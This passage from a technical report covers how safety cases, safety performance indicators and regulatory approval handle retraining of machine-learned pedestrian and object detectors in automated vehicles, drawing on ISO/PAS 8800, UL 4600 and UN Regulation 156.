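ISCaP handles simple retraining well. If a new version of the detector misses 8% of ordinary frames instead of 5.2%, the probability per approach goes up about 60 times, and testers can calculate this without rewriting any claims. But the formula assumes that misses are independent, and whether they are also depends on the model. Salay and colleagues admit that an unusual car may be missed in every frame once it has been missed in one. For such a car, the chance of 14 misses is close to the chance of a single miss, 6.7% instead of 0.00115%. After each retraining,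 testers therefore have to measure how misses cluster as well as how common they are, as with York's growth factor.

The promise holds for a new architecture if the detector still turns lidar data into boxes. If the manufacturer switches to a camera, the lidar test data is useless, and darkness and glare now need their own claims. A change of task has larger effects. Cheng and colleagues give the example of replacing object detection with semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Segmentation can fail in different ways, so the argument needs new claims.

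Downstream changes are the easiest to miss because every measurement of the detector stays the same. Suppose an engineer sets the tracker to drop an object after four missed frames instead of nine. The dangerous number of misses falls from 14 to nine, and the probability of reaching it during an ordinary approach rises about 900-fold, from $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ to about 0.01. Weaker brakes, a higher speed limit or a planner that starts braking later would also change that number of misses.

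A higher frame rate can reduce safety, although Cheng and colleagues treat it as harmless because their vehicle then travels less far before it detects something. In the ISCaP example, the tracker drops the car after nine missed frames, so doubling the rate to 20 frames per second shortens that time from 0.9 seconds to 0.45. The detector then has to miss the car for only 0.95 seconds in total, down from 1.4, to cause a dangerous interruption. ISCaP still helps by showing exactly where the nine frames enter the argument, but it limits what must be revisited only when the model changes and the rest of the car doesn't.

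### Keeping the safety case up to date

According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), developers traditionally review a safety case by hand after a change, checking whether the evidence still supports each claim, whether the argument covers any new safety requirements, and whether its logic still works. The paper proposes software that highlights some of the affected parts. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a more ambitious version that takes a model of the system, the safety case, the links between them and a description of the change, and produces a copy of the safety case with the affected parts marked.

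Such tools need a definition of what kinds of item exist and how they may be connected. A metamodel provides this, for example by requiring every test result to refer to one model version and one test set version. An ontology defines the vocabulary, so that a search for "motorway" also finds a requirement that mentions "highway". Nolte and colleagues argue that traceability for automated driving needs detailed metamodels that connect the car's behaviour to its ODD. They find no existing ontology that is fully connected to what AI components need. York's tree of PODs covers a small part of this, since each attribute's label records whether the attribute is fixed or variable and whether the engineers included it.

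Several recent proposals organise the work that follows after software has found the affected claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes collecting the changes to the system's models, monitoring logs and incident reports in one package, together with the claims they reopen. Each claim is labelled by how much effort it takes to replace its evidence. Tools rerun the checks that take little effort, and people review the complex or high-stakes claims. These criteria can conflict, because a check that is easy to rerun may support a claim on which lives depend.

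*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing and a registry in which auditors could compare versions. Its case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it provides no evidence about cars.

Language models may help find missing links between requirements. *TVR* (2025) describes a tool that shows a language model similar pairs of requirements, some with valid links and some without, before asking whether a new pair is linked. It was right for 98.87% of 2,132 pairs from an automotive system, with about 24 errors. A tool that searches a whole project for links has to check many more pairs. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026) uses a dataset with 83 system requirements and 128 software requirements from six car subsystems, including emergency braking and lane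 keeping. Comparing every system requirement with every software requirement gives 10,624 pairs. At the same accuracy, about 120 answers would be wrong, which could be as many as there are real links.

The type of error matters more than the number of errors. An engineer can delete a false link in a minute, but a missed link may leave a requirement out of every later analysis. The dataset also shows that these tools leave out datasets and model versions, since its 535 items are all requirements, components or test specifications. A tool could link every item correctly and still not detect that someone had retrained the lane detector.

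Automatic review is less developed. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), safety cases and similar arguments can run to several hundred pages, and people still do most of the reviewing. The paper tests language models as reviewers but recommends keeping a person involved. That seems right for now, since a model that checks an argument's form may miss a growth factor in the wrong units.

### When there is no perception output to check

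All these methods assume that perception produces something a requirement can refer to, which may not be true of an end-to-end system. *Argus* (2025) describes the usual end-to-end design, which takes camera images, radar, navigation points and the car's own speed and position as inputs and outputs a short series of waypoints and a desired speed.

Testers cannot apply York's 0.66 m limit to such a car, because its software never outputs an estimated position in the lane. They can still measure whether the car stays in its lane, but they must then use the vehicle-level limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour, which nobody can test directly.

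Benchmark scores alone don't show that these systems are safe. Guan and colleagues note that most public papers on end-to-end driving report better benchmark results but offer no guarantees. *DriveSafer* (2026) points to "blind" models, which plan without seeing the road yet achieved top scores for matching a human driver's path. A close match therefore doesn't prove that perception works. Blind models score lower on newer benchmarks that measure safety directly, but strong averages on these can still hide catastrophic failures.

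One answer is to use whatever intermediate outputs the system has. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that wasn't designed to be modular. The model still produces obstacle detections and lane estimates, which a separate safety layer can check. A perception requirement can refer to these outputs, but meeting it may not make the planned path safe. If the planner doesn't depend on the detections, the model can detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through that pedestrian. Each release would need a test of whether the path changes when the detections change.

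Another approach is to start the hazard analysis from decisions instead of components. *UniSTPA* (2025) includes decisions that developers make during training and deployment, such as rewarding fast cruising so heavily that the car merges badly from a ramp, or setting safety thresholds too leniently. The trace graph then links a hazard to a training objective, a link that a list of perception requirements wouldn't contain. Separate monitors check the car's motion, perception and planned path while it drives. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) adds explicit counterarguments to the safety case for an end-to-end system, so that engineers can record in advance what would make a claim false. Both approaches give engineers more places to attach a requirement, but neither makes the model's internal perception testable.

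The most common proposal is a safety monitor with its own sensors, which brakes when the learned system is about to cause a crash. This seems to make the safety target testable again. If the learned system creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them, the crash rate is $10^{-8}$ per hour. Testers could check the learned system's rate in about 30,000 failure-free hours and the monitor's in 30,000 simulated emergencies. After retraining the learned system, they would only need to repeat its test.

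In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show why this can fail. They trained an end-to-end driver in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. They ran each stage through 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the crashes with the same lidar-based monitor for every stage. The table compares the second and fifth stages in the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

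| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training made the driver safer on its own but made the complete car less safe. The driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. A team that reused the monitor's old success rate would have estimated 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over all traffic levels, when the real figure was 0.174.

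These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers don't apply to a commercial robotaxi, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common. But one example is enough to show that the monitor's test results depend on the model it is paired with. The trace graph therefore needs an arrow from the model version to the monitor's evidence, and each retrained model needs to be tested with its monitor, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

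## How can driving data show that a requirement no longer holds?

Tests before a release cover only the conditions that engineers chose, and a fleet may encounter others within days. A manufacturer can use data from its cars to check whether the claims in its safety case still hold. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose.

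### A measurement, a threshold and a claim

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, 2021, developed with Aaron Kane) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A camera's rate of missed pedestrians is not an SPI on its own, because a 1% miss rate may be harmless in a car with good lidar and dangerous in a car without it. The rate becomes an SPI when engineers attach it to a claim such as "the camera misses at most 5% of pedestrians at night in rain". If the rate in those conditions rises above 5%, the claim is false and something needs to change, even if nobody has been hurt.

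A violation is therefore different from a crash. The camera can exceed its limit for months without a crash because the lidar compensates. A crash can also happen without a violation, because most claims allow for some failures, so only the fleet's combined record can show whether crashes violate the claim. Koopman uses the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet that exactly meets this budget still has a 39% chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million km, so a single incident is weak evidence against the claim. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so three would be a good reason to reject it.

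Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, are meant to warn before anyone is hurt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also warns that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. This is a particular problem for perception, because the car usually can't measure what the claim is about.

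### Counting missed pedestrians without labels

In a test set, people have marked every pedestrian, so testers can count how many the detector misses. Data from the road has no such labels, and the detector leaves no record of the people it misses, so engineers have to count something related to misses instead.

| Proxy | What the software counts | What it misses | What else can raise the count |
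|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor disagreement | People the lidar reports and the camera doesn't | People both sensors miss | Posts that the lidar mistakes for people |
| Late tracks | People whose track starts less than four seconds away | People who never get a track | People who step out from behind a van |
| Hard braking | Sudden braking for a pedestrian | People the car never brakes for | A planner that brakes later |

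Sensor disagreement is probably the best of the three. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (Koopman, 2020) describes a version with three sensors, where the car follows the majority and the software records how often one sensor is outvoted. The weakness is that sensors can fail together. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 pedestrians at night in rain. The camera misses 600 of them and the lidar misses 400, including 200 that both miss. The camera then misses 400 of the 9,600 pedestrians the lidar detects, or 4.2%. The indicator is below 5% although the camera's real miss rate is 6%.

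Engineers can correct for misses that the model shares with the lidar by labelling a random sample of the recordings. If the sample has a real miss rate of 6% and a disagreement rate of 4.2%, the disagreement threshold for a claimed miss rate of 5% should be about 3.5%. Engineers need to repeat the labelling after each retraining, because the new model may share more of its misses with the lidar.

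Late tracks are more directly relevant to braking. At 50 km/h, a track that starts at 30 m leaves about 2.2 seconds instead of the four that SMIRK's requirement assumes. Hard braking is the easiest to record but depends most on the rest of the car. A new planner that brakes earlier and more gently makes hard braking rarer, even if the detector has got worse.

Another possible proxy is the model's own uncertainty, which Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The software can run several models, or one model several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the answers differ. This measure misses every case in which the models are confidently wrong in the same way. Koopman also suggests counting objects that flicker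 between classes, which can reveal that a detector is performing poorly even when the tracker hides the problem.

None of these proxies will reveal a case where no sensor detects a person and that person steps out of the way in time. To find such cases, a company needs outside evidence, such as the school bus camera footage of Waymo's cars in Austin.

Someone also has to make sure the car can record the measurement. If no interface carries the detector's uncertainty to the rest of the software, nobody can monitor it later. Schubert and colleagues propose a process for agreeing early on what to record. Safety engineers derive the quantities to monitor from the hazards, while each function's developers start from its known failures, such as a dirty lens or an overheating processor. A coordinator merges their proposals into one log that gives each indicator's description, unit, range and uncertainty.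 System architects then work out whether the car can supply each indicator.

The process came out of autotech.agil, a German research project with about 40 partners, where the clear division of roles reportedly helped. But it doesn't include thresholds, so its indicators aren't yet SPIs in Koopman's sense. The project also did not manage to trace every decision fully to its reason. TRL, a British transport research company, has proposed a scheme for monitoring vehicles in use, where regulators would develop the thresholds and consult the manufacturer.

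### Updating confidence while the car drives

A dynamic safety case updates the confidence in a claim as data arrives, without engineers having to revise the document. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, developed at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich. Its example is a detector that finds traffic cones for a construction zone assistant.

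They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. The three always add up to 1. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, uncertainty is 1. In tests before release, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then add some uncertainty by hand because the test set may be imperfect.

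While the car drives, the software checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The ten results form a second opinion, $\omega_{\text{SPI}}$, about whether the indicator holds. The software combines it with the existing opinion $\omega$ about the claim:

$$\omega' = \neg\,\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes \left(\omega \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}}\right)$$

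The symbol $\oplus$ pools the evidence by adding the successes and failures, which always reduces uncertainty. The symbol $\neg$ swaps belief and disbelief, so disbelief in the indicator becomes a challenge to the claim. The operator $\boxtimes$, from earlier work by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), then moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to that challenge. In the simplest version, the share of belief that moves equals the indicator's disbelief.

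The table applies this version to two invented runs, both starting with an uncertainty of 0.20. One run has no violations. In the other, five of the ten frames in the second window are violations.

| Windows completed | Uncertainty in both runs | Belief, no violations | Belief, violations in window 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
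| 3 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Belief that the requirement holds halves within ten frames and then takes 12 clean windows to return to 0.88. The researchers' runs in the CARLA simulator follow the same pattern. When the detector missed several cones in one run, probably because other cones hid them, belief dropped and then slowly recovered. In a run without violations, belief rose steadily. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it supplied too little data.

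The indicator needs work. The software counts a frame as a success if no cones are in range, so confidence in the cone detector can recover while the car drives along an empty road. At ten frames per second, the 12 clean windows would take 12 seconds. Skipping those frames would be better. The threshold is also loose compared with the test result. A detector that misses four cones out of ten in every frame has a recall of 60%, yet it never causes a violation, and belief in its performance keeps rising.

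The simulator also provides the true position of every cone. On a real road, the method would have to use a proxy such as disagreement with the lidar.

### Quick penalties or exact counting?

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a rule that lowers belief faster after violations than an ordinary Bayesian update, which would only add the new successes and failures to the old ones. They do this because a violation may require prompt action, while the absence of violations is only weak evidence that accumulates slowly. For instance, if five violations appear in a window after 2,000 frames without a violation, simple counting would lower belief from 0.999 to 0.996, a change nobody would notice, while their rule lowers it to 0.58.

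That makes the rule a good alarm, but its output is hard to interpret as confidence in the claim. Suppose the claim allows violations in five frames out of 100, and the detector has them in only one. After 10,000 frames, simple counting gives a belief of 0.99 in the claim, while the penalty rule gives about 0.11. Each violation removes a share of all the belief built up so far, while successive clean frames add less and less, so belief drifts towards zero however good the detector is. A smaller penalty would only slow this drift.

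A good record before a lapse can even slow recovery. In the run in the table, belief takes 14 clean windows to climb from 0.44 to 0.90. When the same lapse follows 2,000 clean frames, recovery takes 644 clean windows.

A company could avoid these problems by using the penalty rule to trigger an investigation and simple counting to estimate the failure rate. The researchers also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period, and giving evidence less weight as it ages. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how the counting might work, using Bayesian updates to revise the estimated risk across a whole system, with an example from aviation. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, which seems right.

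### When the driving situation is uncertain

A single failure rate for a whole fleet can hide poor performance in some conditions, just as an average over a test set can. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate record for each situation, such as rain at night. These situations resemble York's partial operational domains. However, the car may be unable to classify its current situation. Light rain at dusk, for example, could count as wet or dry, and as day or night.

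CUBICS handles this by splitting each observation. If the car estimates a probability $P_i$ that it is in situation $i$, the software updates that situation's record as follows, where $x$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + P_i\,x, \qquad s_i \leftarrow s_i + P_i\,(1-x)$$

If the car assigns an 80% probability to rain and misses a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. To estimate overall performance, it weights each situation by how often it occurs.

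The researchers first tried CUBICS on an invented detector in eight situations, each a combination of rain, wind and time of day. Over the course of 5,000 simulated observations, the estimates approached the true failure rates, though they remained more uncertain for the rarer situations. The researchers then ran a real detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. The table shows some of the results for detecting people.

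| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall recall of 0.653 is a good description of performance on a clear day but a very poor one for a foggy dawn. CUBICS gives the same overall estimate with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little is known about rare situations. The dataset had only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a recall of 0.33 for this situation with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than reporting 0%.

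The foggy result may already be evidence of a real weakness in the detector, though Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data. If the detector's recall in fog were 0.653 and its misses were independent, the chance of it finding five or fewer of the 22 people would be about 1 in 18,000. However, the 22 people may come from only a few images, so the misses may not be independent.

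Neither experiment tested splitting observations by situation, because the situation was always known in the simulation and the BDD100K images came with labels for weather and time of day. The closest test moved some clear-day results into the foggy record, as a faulty weather classifier might. If just 1% of the clear-day cases end up in the foggy record, its estimated recall rises from 0.25 to 0.51. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases as wrongly assigned cases arrive, but by their formula the foggy record's uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

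Splitting can cause the same problem without any classifier error. If the car gives every clear-day frame a 1% chance of being foggy, the foggy record receives the same 42 cases' worth of clear-day evidence. Since few frames are foggy, engineers could check the frames most likely to be foggy by hand and leave the rest out of the foggy record.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

CUBICS requires someone to choose the situations in advance, but Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) use software to find them in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They ran a detector on 6,127 BDD100K images and recorded where it missed objects. An algorithm then grouped the images by weather, type of road, time of day, and measurements such as brightness and contrast. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that how strongly an image belongs to one depends on how closely it resembles a typical member.

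The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One consists of very dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. Salvi and colleagues turned both groups into exclusions from the ODD, written in the style of ISO 34503. An engineer can read these exclusions and look at a typical image for each, which is much easier than interpreting the detector's internal activity. But the exclusions give a single value for brightness instead of a range, so the engineer still has to choose the brightness limit.

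The same rules can run in the car as a monitor that warns when conditions are unreliable. In the images that remained inside the ODD, about one in 200 contained a hazardous miss. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them, though it raised false alarms on only about 3% of images. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of images, which would make the car almost unusable. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their fuzzy monitor improves safety without much loss of availability. It did preserve availability, but it did not improve safety where hazardous misses are concerned.

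The rules therefore look more useful for writing the operating limits than for enforcing them. Salvi and colleagues also assume that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD, which is hard to do when conditions such as fog impair the camera itself.

### What to change after an alarm

An alarm shows that driving data conflicts with a claim, but not which of the two to fix. Ratiu and colleagues describe three kinds of response: updating the system, restricting its operation, and updating the safety case and its indicators.

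Suppose the rate of disagreement between camera and lidar at night in rain rises from 2.5% to 5%, above the threshold of 3.5%. Engineers should check the lidar first, because new lidar software that finds more people or posts would raise the rate even if the camera's detector hadn't changed. If the lidar isn't the cause, they can run the recorded images through the previous model. If the previous model finds most of the people the new one missed, the retraining caused negative flips and the new model needs repair. If both models miss them, the conditions have probably changed, perhaps because the cars now use unlit roads. The company can then keep the cars off those roads until it has a model that works there. Ratiu and colleagues' restrictions range from a lower speed to grounding the fleet, depending on how much the risk has increased.

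Sometimes the requirement is wrong because it rests on a false assumption. For example, engineers might have chosen the 5% limit on the assumption that a car meets one pedestrian per 100 km at night in rain, while the fleet data shows four. The limit would then have to fall to 1.25% to keep the number of misses per kilometre at the intended level. An indicator for the miss rate would not reveal this, because every car may be within the old limit. The company needs another indicator for the assumption, in this case the number of pedestrians a car meets per 100 km at night in rain.

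A requirement can also be too strict, for instance if most of the people the system missed were standing behind a fence. But raising a limit is the easiest way to stop an alarm, so the team should have to show in the hazard analysis why the old limit was wrong.

Ratiu and colleagues propose additional indicators, called meta-SPIs, to check whether the existing indicators and the responses to violations are working. One detects repeat violations after a response. It would have flagged Waymo's school bus fix of November 2025, since cars passed stopped buses again afterwards. Another detects new violations that occur before the team has finished analysing the old ones, a situation that calls for immediate precautions. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tried the meta-SPIs on a fleet.

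### Unforeseen hazards, rare events and new releases

An indicator measures only what someone thought to measure. CUBICS, for example, has no record for a situation nobody defined, and Ratiu and colleagues concede that there may be no sufficient set of SPIs in an open world. Koopman's partial answer is to count surprises, meaning incidents that reveal a gap in the requirements or the ODD rather than an ordinary software bug. If surprises still occur every few hours, the company should expect more of them after deployment. Counting surprises works only if people investigate odd behaviour that did no harm. Even a low rate is only mildly reassuring, since one surprise can be fatal.

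Serious events are also too rare to give a quick answer, as the 640 million hours for York's strictest perception limit showed. Leading indicators can reveal a problem much sooner. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 produces a late track and one in 10 million ends in a collision. If a faulty release doubles both rates, 10,000 encounters should produce about 20 late tracks instead of 10, which is strong evidence of a problem. Equally strong evidence from collisions would take 100 million encounters. Late tracks are useful only if they predict collisions, so UL 4600 recommends comparing the predictions with the harm that later occurs.

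More driving can't fully make up for changes in the software. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety mailing list, that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. UL 4600 requires companies to record which configuration produced each piece of SPI data and to consider whether an update calls for new SPIs. CUBICS, by contrast, gives old and new data equal weight. If a new release found only 20 of its first 50 people on rainy nights, the combined estimate would fall only from 0.58 to 0.56, although the new data alone suggests about 0.40.

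Running the new detector on old recordings is better than starting its performance record from zero, especially for fog, where data takes longest to collect. The detector's output can't change images that the cameras have already recorded, so a company can rebuild much of that record before the release. This is less reliable for the whole car, because a different driving decision would have changed what the cameras recorded next. After a change of camera, the old recordings may be of little use.

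### Evidence from real fleets

Tests of these methods have used simulation and recorded images. Companies use similar measurements on public roads but publish little about how well the measurements work.

Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, the same week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox (2026) reports that it updates the safety case before every safety-relevant release and tracks near misses and compliance with traffic rules. It also runs recorded drives through its latest software. If the risk on the road is higher than expected, it may restrict, pause or ground its cars. The framework contains no thresholds or results for individual indicators.

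Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, includes a section on SPIs in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Aurora also describes using fleet data to calculate SPIs and spot trends and regressions.

Waymo (2025) checks its safety predictions against data collected after deployment. In June 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This figure is valuable evidence about the whole car, but it can't test a particular claim because it averages over all driving. Waymo's own monitoring, however, found the first known school bus violation.

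There seems to be no public example of an SPI that led a company to correct an outdated perception requirement before an incident exposed it. A company could provide one by publishing one SPI's claim, threshold, and values over several releases, along with what engineers changed each time the SPI crossed the threshold.

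## What do standards and regulators require when the software changes?

The country mostly determines whether anyone outside the company must review a retrained model before it reaches the road. The invented pedestrian detector from earlier improved on average after retraining but now exceeds its 5% error limit at night in rain. ISO's documents describe a process that should catch this, but following them is generally voluntary. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the manufacturer may have to show the change to an authority before releasing it. In the United States, the manufacturer can release the new version without approval but is responsible if the software turns out to be defective.

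### The detector under the ISO documents

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific about learned components. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers, count 49 mandatory requirements in its clauses 7 to 15. These follow an AI safety lifecycle, which for the detector goes roughly like this:

1. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle hand down a safety requirement, such as SMIRK's rule about pedestrians less than four seconds away.
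2. The AI developers refine it (clause 9). They define the range of inputs, decide which errors to restrict, and choose metrics and thresholds. The 5% limit at night in rain would come from this step.
3. They choose a design, build the datasets, train and test the model, and analyse what its errors could do (clauses 10 to 13).
4. If the model misses a requirement, they return to an earlier step or ask for a safeguard elsewhere in the car, such as a lower speed in rain.
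5. They evaluate the assurance argument, which is the AI system's part of the safety case (clause 8).
6. After release, they keep checking whether the requirements and the argument are still valid (clause 14).

The retrained detector should fail at step 4, provided that the team tests night in rain separately.

Clause 14 of ISO's August 2024 draft is the most relevant to later releases. It covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk this reveals, choosing countermeasures, and then retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model. It also calls for developers to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically. The draft has a subsection on dataset maintenance too.

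Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out that standards of this kind state what to achieve but rarely how. So the developer picks the 5%, and decides whether rainy nights need their own limit and how much of the old evidence to reuse for a new model. A company that set a threshold only for the average error rate would have a weak argument, but an assessor would have to notice what was missing.

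Part 8 of ISO 26262 adds a procedure for changes. Someone files a change request that gives the reason and identifies the exact configuration. In an impact analysis, engineers then work out which documents and components the change affects and what it could do to safety, and an authorised person accepts, rejects or postpones it. This suits hand-written code, where the request can point to the lines that will change. For the detector, an accurate description might be "trained on 40,000 more images", which reveals almost nothing about its new behaviour. Engineers therefore have to compare the outputs of the old and new models as part of the impact analysis, and include the dataset and labelling rules in the configuration.

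ISO 21448 covers the reverse case, where the model stays the same but what cars encounter on the road changes. It requires the manufacturer to plan field monitoring before release and to reassess the risk when monitoring reveals a new hazard or triggering condition (one that sets off unsafe behaviour). If cars start braking late for people under large umbrellas, for example, the engineers have to add umbrellas to their analysis and decide whether the remaining risk is still acceptable.

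A third edition of ISO 26262 is in development, but Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, writing in June 2026, still used the 2018 edition, along with the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO produces quickly for a fast-moving field, and it is often a precursor to a full standard.

### How companies follow ISO/PAS 8800

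Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 practitioners and researchers about using ISO/PAS 8800 in continuous delivery, where the release pipeline keeps the software ready to deploy after every change. Some of them knew the document, but companies largely lacked formal frameworks for following it. The thesis suggests this is because no law requires conformance and the specification is still maturing.

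Interviewees described difficulties throughout the pipeline. They said that standards don't always fit agile development, and that a mismatch between standards and real conditions adds verification work and leads to shortcuts. They also said that the many combinations of hardware and software increase the number of tests. These pressures matter for the detector because teams can easily save effort on a rare slice, which barely affects the overall score.

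The thesis also cites earlier interviews by Nouri and colleagues, who found that impact analysis, hazard analysis and safety argumentation are slow and expensive, and that hazard analysis is hard to combine with agile work. This makes it difficult to repeat all three for every release, though the trace graphs and templates described above could reduce the work after a simple retraining.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld drew up two charts. One covers five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 and shows, for each stage of the lifecycle, how much human oversight is needed and how far AI tools could assist with or automate the work. The other rates how prominent each clause is in each phase of a machine-learning pipeline, from 1 to 3. In six follow-up interviews, participants evaluated the charts. They were open to using AI tools throughout, disagreed about how much to automate, and insisted on keeping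 people involved because people are accountable.

Twelve interviews are too few to estimate what share of companies has a formal framework, and the follow-ups collected opinions of the charts, not results from using them on a release. But the main finding is plausible because the specification was less than two years old. According to the thesis, many car companies automate delivery but still have a person approve each deployment. That person could refuse to release the detector until they see its results at night in rain.

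### When an update needs a new approval

Much of the world uses type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Under a UN agreement from 1958, countries recognise one another's approvals for the UN regulations they apply. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers software changes made after approval.

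The rule works on two levels. At the first, the authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, which is its processes for planning, checking and recording updates, and issues a certificate. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, this is very different from a conventional regulation, and the agency's auditors interview company staff as well as reading documents. In the EU, the rule has applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer sends them updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

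Second, the manufacturer must consider three questions when it assesses each update. The table applies them to the detector and to a later decision to allow the cars onto unlit suburban roads.

| Question | Retrained detector, same ODD | Unlit roads added to the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Do entries in the approval documents need to change? | Perhaps not, if they don't describe the model | Yes, if they state the ODD |
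| Do the test results no longer cover the vehicle? | Arguable | Yes, if the tests used lit streets |
| Does a change to the car's functions affect its approval? | Probably not | Probably |

If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval, according to a flowchart by Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis.

The second question is the difficult one for retraining. On a strict reading, new weights make nearly every old test of the detector obsolete, so every retraining would go to the authority. On a loose reading, the approval tests still cover the car as long as it would pass them again, which it might well do even if it missed more people at night in rain. The manufacturer makes the first judgement and has an obvious interest in the loose reading.

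The regulation requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether any of those systems have type approval, whether the manufacturer asked for approval, and that the update passed verification and validation. A company that checked only the retrained detector's average performance could truthfully record that the detector had passed.

Identifying which detector was running is harder from the car itself. Software that matters for an approval has an identification number called an RXSWIN, but the manufacturer has to change it only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the company decides that retraining doesn't affect the approval, the old and new detectors carry the same number. An investigator who reads the number from a crashed car can identify the approval but needs the company's records to find out which detector was running.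 GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a record on a website that follows vehicle rules, includes a paper on the newer version of the regulation that proposes deleting the duty to declare every change of software version, on the grounds that manufacturers already declare versions under each regulation that covers updates. This would reduce duplication but make the company's internal records even more important.

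If a manufacturer fits a better camera to new cars and retrains the detector for it, cars already on the road still need a model for the old camera, perhaps for ten years. GlobalAutoRegs' entry for *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers seek new approvals that separate the software for registered vehicles from that for new ones, avoiding repeat tests where possible. Safety requirements would then need to cover both versions of the detector, with different cameras and possibly different limits.

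The UN group responsible for R156 may also define categories of updates, according to its mandate on GlobalAutoRegs. A category for retraining within an unchanged ODD would be especially useful, because the group could specify which comparisons a manufacturer must make before deciding not to contact the authority.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use UN type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, which has no type approval.

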